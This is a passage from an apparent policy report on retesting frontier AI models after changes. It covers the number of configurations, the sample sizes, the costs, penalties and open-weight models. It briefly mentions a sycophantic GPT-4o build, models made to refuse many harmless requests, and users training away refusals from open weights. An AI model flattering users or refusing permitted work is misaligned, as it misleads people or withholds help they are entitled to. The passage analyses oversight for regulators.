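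Illinois could take a small step sooner. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary on a legislation-tracking website, lists issuing guidance among the duties of the state's emergency management agency. The agency could recommend that developers' machine-readable summaries include a field identifying the tested build. Requiring developers to test another build would probably take new legislation in Illinois too.

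### How many tests

Consider a company with three access tiers, four products and two reasoning settings. It serves

3 × 4 × 2 = 24 configurations.

If a company with 24 configurations makes 30 changes a year, each affecting every configuration, and the law requires a full evaluation of each configuration after every change, the company has to run 24 × 30 = 720 full evaluations a year. These figures are illustrative, but not unrealistically high for a company that sells a chatbot, an API, a coding agent and a business product.

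Time would become a problem before money did. If each evaluation took the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, 30 evaluations in a row would take 600 business days, and a year has about 250. The company could test several changes at once, but then it would have to decide which combination to test.

Now suppose only four of the 30 changes are material. Testing all 24 configurations after each would take 96 full evaluations. The company could reduce this to 16 by testing only four configurations each time: the version with the fewest safeguards and one demanding build from each access tier. It would have to explain why those four represent the other 20. Ten smaller changes might need short tests on six configurations each, and the remaining 16 changes would need only an entry in the record.

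Even a short test has to be fairly large. Suppose that 1% of a build's answers to a set of risky prompts are harmful, and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 2%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of prompts for each build is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The company can reuse the old build's results if it kept them and the test has not changed. Testing 24 configurations would then take about 55,000 prompts, and testing all of them after each of 30 changes would take about 1.7 million.

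The formula assumes the prompts are independent. Ten versions of the same jailbreak provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number required rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 4,400 prompts per build.

Testing more configurations also raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of the 24 configurations had changed, independent tests at the 5% level would have a 71% chance of showing at least one apparent change. Dividing the 5% threshold by 24 would reduce that chance to about 5%, but each configuration would then need about 4,500 prompts. It may take fewer prompts to run the smaller test first and repeat it with new prompts on any configuration that appears to have changed.

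### What the tests might cost

Neither the Code nor SB 53 estimates the cost of compliance. The Code says risk assessment deserves "significant investment of time and resources" and suggests that companies share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

ARC Prize's Standard harness run of Astra cost $26,000, which gives a rough starting point. That run tested puzzle-solving, so a biological evaluation with human experts could cost much more and a set of refusal questions much less. Investigations can be far more expensive; METR used about $400,000 in API credits for one after the Hugging Face attack.

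The estimates below assume a cost of $26,000 for each full evaluation and ten cents for each prompt in a short test. They also assume that three people need 20 business days for the first full evaluation after a change, that repeating it on another configuration takes two person-days, and that a short test takes half a person-day.

| Rule | Full evaluations a year | Computing cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
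| All 30 changes, all 24 configurations | 720 | $18.7 million | 3,180 person-days |
| Four material changes, all 24 configurations | 96 | $2.5 million | 424 person-days |
| Four material changes, four configurations each, plus 60 short tests | 16 | $0.43 million | 294 person-days |

*Illustrative estimates. Only the $26,000 and the 20 business days come from published figures.*

Computing costs depend on the total number of full evaluations, but staff time depends much more on how many changes require a full evaluation, because a team that has built a test can run it on another configuration fairly easily. A regulator that wants to limit the burden should therefore first decide carefully which changes are material, then which configurations can represent the others.

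Human review could raise the estimate. If people checked one in 20 of the answers to the 1.7 million prompts and spent two minutes on each, they would need about 2,800 hours. The same check would take about 230 hours for the 138,000 answers produced by the 60 short tests in the cheapest option. Skipping it would save money but leave all the grading to an automated judge, which may misgrade answers from a new build.

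Outside evaluators and auditors add further costs. Charnock and colleagues note that when evaluators get more access, company staff have to spend time setting up secure systems and supervising the work. Common standards and a dedicated contact person could reduce that burden. In Illinois, large developers will also pay fees to cover the state's administrative costs.

A shortage of qualified evaluators may limit outside testing more than money does. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If a law required outsiders to test every material change, several companies could be waiting for the same evaluators. Reserving outside tests for the largest changes would make better use of the evaluators' time.

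The penalty also has to be large enough to make companies comply. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a company that skipped $2.5 million of tests could save money if a court treated the omission as one violation. Counting each untested build as a separate violation would give companies a stronger reason to comply, as would an order to stop serving the build. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down covered models fully, but SB 53 does not, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

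### Delay, smaller developers and changes just below the limit

Developers could object that retesting delays safety fixes. The objection is serious if the rule has no exceptions, since a 20-day test would have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o in service for weeks longer. Letting developers release urgent fixes before testing them removes most of the delay. Developers might then call ordinary updates urgent, so the authority should be able to review their notices and withdraw the exception from a company that misuses it. Urgent fixes should still be tested after release, because a prompt meant to improve safety can make a model refuse many harmless requests.

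The burden on smaller developers depends on which companies the rule covers. A company with one access tier, one product and two reasoning settings has two configurations, so it would need far fewer tests than the company in the example, but it would still have to build the first test, which takes most of the staff time. The $430,000 computing bill for the cheapest option is less than 0.1% of revenue at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but more than 2% for a company with revenue of $20 million. Public test sets and letting small companies share evaluators would help. The Code already lets smaller signatories give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations.

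Exempting small companies permanently would be harder to justify. In passing SB 53, the legislature found that small companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be necessary. Crowell & Moring also report projections that the number of models above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule that today's largest laboratories can manage could eventually apply to companies with much smaller safety teams.

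Any fixed limit also gives developers a reason to keep each change just below it. If they could increase inference compute by up to 50% without a full evaluation, three successive increases of 40% would raise it to about 2.7 times the original level. The sample clause prevents this by adding up all changes since the last full evaluation.

Test results can drift in the same way. Suppose four updates each raise the share of harmful answers by 0.3 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 2.2% in total. With 2,300 prompts per build, a comparison with the previous build would detect the first rise only about 16% of the time. Comparing every build with the last fully evaluated one would make the total increase much easier to detect. The FDA's example likewise compares each retrained monitor with the original device.

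A developer could still design changes to avoid the list. For example, it might reword a system prompt to get an effect that would otherwise take further training. A general duty to retest after any change the developer expects to increase risk materially would cover some of these cases, but it would again rely on the developer's judgement. Inspectors could check that judgement by testing a few recorded changes that the developer had considered minor.

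A broader objection is that detailed rules soon become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a strong argument against writing a particular benchmark or harness into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring a record of builds, which doesn't depend on the test used. It applies partly to the list of material changes, which legislators could have an agency review every year.

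### Open-weight models

The sample clause works only while the provider controls the build. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can choose the system prompt, add tools, compress the model or train away its refusals. The developer can't list all of those builds, so it can't test them all.

Licences and written policies do little to restore control. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a document that describes the model, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% used permissive open-source licences, which leave little room to restrict how people use a model.

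Many of those 500 models are probably too small for the frontier laws, so the percentages are weak evidence about the most capable ones. But the practical problem applies to large models too. Chae and colleagues point out that even where a use policy is legally enforceable, developers of open models often cannot monitor what others do with them or correct it. They propose a standard safety card covering a model's origins, the influences on its safety training and the results of safety tests. The card would help a business that builds on the model, but it would describe the published version, not the one the business creates.

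For open weights, a demanding test before publication is more useful. The developer should assume that users will remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and connect strong tools. The Code goes some way toward this by requiring signatories to consider their release strategy when they choose safeguards and to test those safeguards against fine-tuning attacks. If the model is too dangerous without its safeguards, the developer should not rely on a system prompt or an external classifier to justify publishing it.

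The developer could also offer the model through an API before releasing the weights, a staged approach that the Code lists as a possible safeguard. If problems appeared during the API stage, the developer could withhold the weights, which can't be recalled once published. The API stage would not reveal every later use, because scaffolds and training methods will improve after publication.

A separate duty would make sense for companies that host open models. Hosts such as Together AI or Groq can record which copy they serve, its numerical precision and the filters they apply, and can run short tests after a change. The law could limit this duty to hosts with many users or to models above the frontier threshold. The EU could not base the duty on the one-third compute test, because that test would miss most of a host's changes. California would need new legislation, since SB 53 does not cover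 hosts. Neither approach would cover a person who runs the model on their own computer, so the last test any developer can be required to run for that build is the one before publication.
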